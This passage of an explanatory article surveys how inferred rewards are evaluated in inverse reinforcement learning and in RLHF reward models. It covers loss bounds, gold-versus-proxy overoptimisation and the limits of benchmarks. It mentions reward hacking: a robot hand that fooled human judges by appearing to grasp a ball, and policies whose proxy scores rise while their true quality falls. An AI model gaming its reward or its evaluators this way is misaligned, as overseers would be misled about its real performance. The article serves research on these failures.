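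| Parameter error | Needed as weights on the same features | None | Not needed | Not needed |
| Correlation of returns | Needed for the sampled episodes | A set of episodes | Not needed once episodes exist | Not needed |
| EPIC | Needed, even for impossible transitions | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| DARD | Needed, mostly for possible transitions | Needed | A model, which can be learned | Not needed |
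| STARC | Needed for possible transitions | All transitions, or a sample | A model or samples | Not needed, but a fixed policy's value is |
| SRRD | Needed for the sampled transitions | A sample, which can be sparse | Only what the sample contains | Not needed |

In a simulated gridworld, the evaluator has everything in this table and can report a distance next to the score with little extra work. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting both. For R1, readers could see from a score of 100% and a distance of 0.76 that the plan is right but much of the reward behind it is wrong.

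## What replaces the score when the true reward is unknown?

Nobody can calculate percent of maximum reward for a real person, because the numerator requires the true reward to score the plan and the denominator requires it to find the best plan. Suppose a recorded driver takes the slower of two routes home. An IRL method may infer that she likes the scenery, and a planner can find the best route for that reward, but nothing in the recording shows what the route is worth to her. Regret has the same problem. An evaluator can still measure how well a method predicts her later choices, but that tests the inferred reward and the demonstrator model together.

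### Supplying a known reward

The simplest way around the problem is to simulate the demonstrator, as Shah and colleagues did. The true reward is then known, but the demonstrator has only the biases its designer put in. Each of the twelve simulated demonstrators in their benchmark has at most one systematic bias, with or without noise. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real people show many kinds of suboptimality at once, including some that nobody has modelled. A high score on simulated demonstrators is evidence about real ones only if both make similar mistakes.

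Experimenters can also give real people a goal, such as earning points by set rules, then treat the points as the true reward and calculate the full percentage. Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies that collected human demonstrations on tasks with known rewards. Those studies used the rewards to fit models of the demonstrators, for example by estimating how random people's choices were or what people believed about the dynamics.

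This approach works only if people pursue the assigned reward. Suppose the assigned rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and −10, but A is tedious, which lowers its value to one participant by 5. For her, the options are worth 5, 6 and −10, so she picks B. A method that infers her reward correctly leads the planner to B and scores 60% under the assigned reward, while one that ignores her behaviour and happens to guess A scores 100%. Paying participants can reduce the gap between their own rewards and the assigned ones, but it doesn't show how well a method would infer the goals people have outside the experiment.

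### Asking people to judge the behaviour

An evaluator can also plan for the inferred reward, show people the resulting behaviour, and ask whether they approve of it or prefer it to the behaviour from another plan. This needs no written reward, but it tests only the plan. R1 and the true reward both lead to A, so judges would see the same behaviour from both and couldn't tell that R1 swaps B and C. A preference between two plans also doesn't show how far the better one falls short of the best possible plan.

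Judges can also be wrong about the plan. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

### Bounding the loss with a posterior

If an evaluator can work out how probable each candidate reward is, they can limit the likely loss without knowing which candidate is true. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for any plan, however it was produced. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they fix the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1, since otherwise rescaling the reward could make the loss any size. They also assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and use the likelihood formula from earlier, with a parameter c in place of 1/η. It expresses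 confidence in the demonstrator, from 0 for random behaviour to infinity for perfect behaviour. Starting from a uniform prior, the method draws N rewards from the posterior, using a version of Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm. For each sampled reward Rᵢ it calculates

Zᵢ = J(π(Rᵢ); Rᵢ) − J(π; Rᵢ)

which is the regret of plan π if Rᵢ were the true reward. The evaluator sorts these losses from smallest to largest and reports the k-th, where

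k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

Here α sets how bad a case the bound should cover, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In finance, the loss at level α is called the *value at risk*.

For example, suppose the plan picks B and the evaluator has 100 sampled rewards. B loses 4 under 90 of them, 10 under another eight and 30 under the last two. With α at 0.95, the 95th smallest loss is 10, but the formula gives k = 99, so the bound is the 99th smallest loss, which is 30. The higher k allows for sampling error in where the worst 5% starts. With 1,000 samples in the same proportions, k is 961 and the bound drops to 10.

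The same procedure works with percentages. The evaluator would calculate the plan's percent of maximum reward under each sampled reward and report one of the lowest values, although samples with a best return close to zero would distort the result. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) defines the general problem as finding a lower bound that a chosen statistic of the plan and the true reward exceeds with high probability. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds a normalised loss so that a robot can determine when it has enough demonstrations. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, the bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

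Brown and Niekum tested their method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with optimal demonstrators. After one demonstration of 100 steps, their bound on the loss averaged 0.94, compared with 142.59 for an older bound by Syed and Schapire. The older bound was uninformative because the loss in these grids cannot exceed 10, given that the rewards of two squares differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Lowering it to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations. The new bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials, which Brown and Niekum could check only because they had generated the true rewards themselves.

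They also ranked three driving policies from a single demonstration of safe driving, without specifying a true reward. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoids collisions, 1.09 for one that ignores other cars, and 2.44 for one that tries to hit them. A simpler bound, which compares only how often each feature occurs, ranked the safe policy last. That policy prefers the right lane, whereas the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and this difference in lane use outweighed the rarer collisions.

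### When the demonstrator model is wrong

The bound's reliability depends on the demonstrator model used to compute the posterior. When Brown and Niekum's demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, setting c to 50 made the method treat those random actions as deliberate, and the bound often fell below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were still tighter than the feature-based bound.

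Changing c can correct for noise but not for a systematic bias. The myopic robot in the corridor, for example, steps left from square 2 and stays on square 1. Suppose an observer treats the robot as nearly optimal and considers two candidate rewards, the true (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) and the false (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 3). Each further step on square 1 raises the probability of the false reward. Stepping left loses nothing under that reward, so the bound on the loss shrinks to zero as data accumulates, while the true loss stays at 14.3.

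Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate that explains when this happens. Given unlimited data, treating a demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions more often than other actions, which the myopic robot on square 2 does not do.

An evaluator could repeat the calculation with several plausible demonstrator models and report the highest bound. Someone would still have to decide which models are plausible. A demonstrator model that minimises the reversed reward always fits the behaviour, so including every model that fits would push the bound towards the worst possible loss.

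### A gold reward for language models

Language models are the main large-scale case of optimising an inferred reward, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats their training as a form of IRL. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt. A *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to output a number, learns a score r for each response so that

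P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. The true reward is what people want from a response, and nobody can calculate it.

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model serves as R* and the proxy as R̂.

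They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far the responses had moved from those of the original policy, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

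best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. With best-of-n, the gold score rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and is back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Larger proxies have a lower β for both methods, so their gold scores hold up under stronger optimisation.

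Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In place of a gold model, that study used GPT-4's judgements of the responses.

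The proxy and gold rewards still diverge in recent training runs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy scored responses against lists of written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

Some failures don't lower the gold score. *CriticHack* (2026) describes simulated robots whose success rate rose during training while one kind of error became more common. A gold score that counts only successes would rise in this case too.

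The gold model is also only a stand-in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, it picked a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Gao and colleagues note that single questions are noisy, but this one shows an error in the gold model that no comparison between proxy and gold could detect. They name the gap between labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their study.

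### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models by *accuracy*, the share of response pairs or sets in which the model gives the best response the highest score. But evidence suggests that accuracy predicts little about the quality of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark.

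Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a policy with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the final tests.

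| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| 3 matched but deliberately poor | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| 5 mismatched | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 56.4 |

A reward model is mismatched if it started from a different language model than the policy did, or learned from preferences about different prompts. Of the 17 reward models Malik and colleagues tested, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, gave the best result when it only picked among 16 responses, but PPO with the same model barely improved the policy. Without the three deliberately poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. The correlation may not be negative elsewhere, because it depends on how many mismatched models they included. They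 also report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline after the peak.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough. Reinforcement learning needs differences in reward between the responses the policy is likely to write. If a reward model ranks these responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy gets almost no signal to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

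To test this, they used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five proxies on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by squeezing the ground-truth scores together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, these figures are more useful for illustrating the theorem than for estimating the size of the effect in practice.

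An exact planner would give the squeezed reward model 100% of maximum reward, because the response that the model scores highest for each prompt also has the highest true reward. The model's weakness appears only with a planner that learns gradually. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on which language model was being trained, so a single ranking of reward models can't be right for every language model.

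Newer studies point the same way:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily give a better chat model. Its reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while one with 72 billion kept lengths stable.
- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.
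- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether benchmarks rank reward models in the same order as the policies trained with them. The rank correlation for PPO was 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others. All its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models, and with six, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

Benchmarks seem useful for rejecting bad reward models and for deciding which reward model to use when selecting among a few responses. For reinforcement learning, developers still have to train the policy and evaluate its behavior using a stand-in for the true reward, such as a gold model, a set of tests or human judges.

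### Where the comparison with IRL breaks down

Preference data can contain information that demonstrations lack, since a person comparing two poor responses says which is worse. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the zero point that the percentage depends on. Gao and colleagues set the original policy's average score to zero, so their gold scores measure improvement over that policy and can't be read as a share of a maximum.

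RLHF also doesn't usually aim for the plan with the highest inferred reward. It maximises

E[r] − λ × KL divergence from the original policy

and the penalty makes the scale of the reward matter. If the original policy picks A, B and C equally often and λ is 1, the optimal policy for R2 picks A 27% of the time and earns 7.1 out of 10. If R2 is multiplied by ten, the policy picks B almost every time and earns 6. Percent of maximum reward, which uses an unrestricted planner, would be 60% in both cases. In practice the penalty may not offer much protection. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

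The maximum reward in the denominator is the hardest part of the score to replace. Value iteration finds the best return in a gridworld, but no method can search all possible responses for the one with the highest gold score. Training a policy directly on the gold reward gives a reference point, but not a maximum. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on one proxy improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself during the first couple of passes through the data. Searching harder for the highest gold score wouldn't solve this, because it would increasingly find responses that the gold model overrates.
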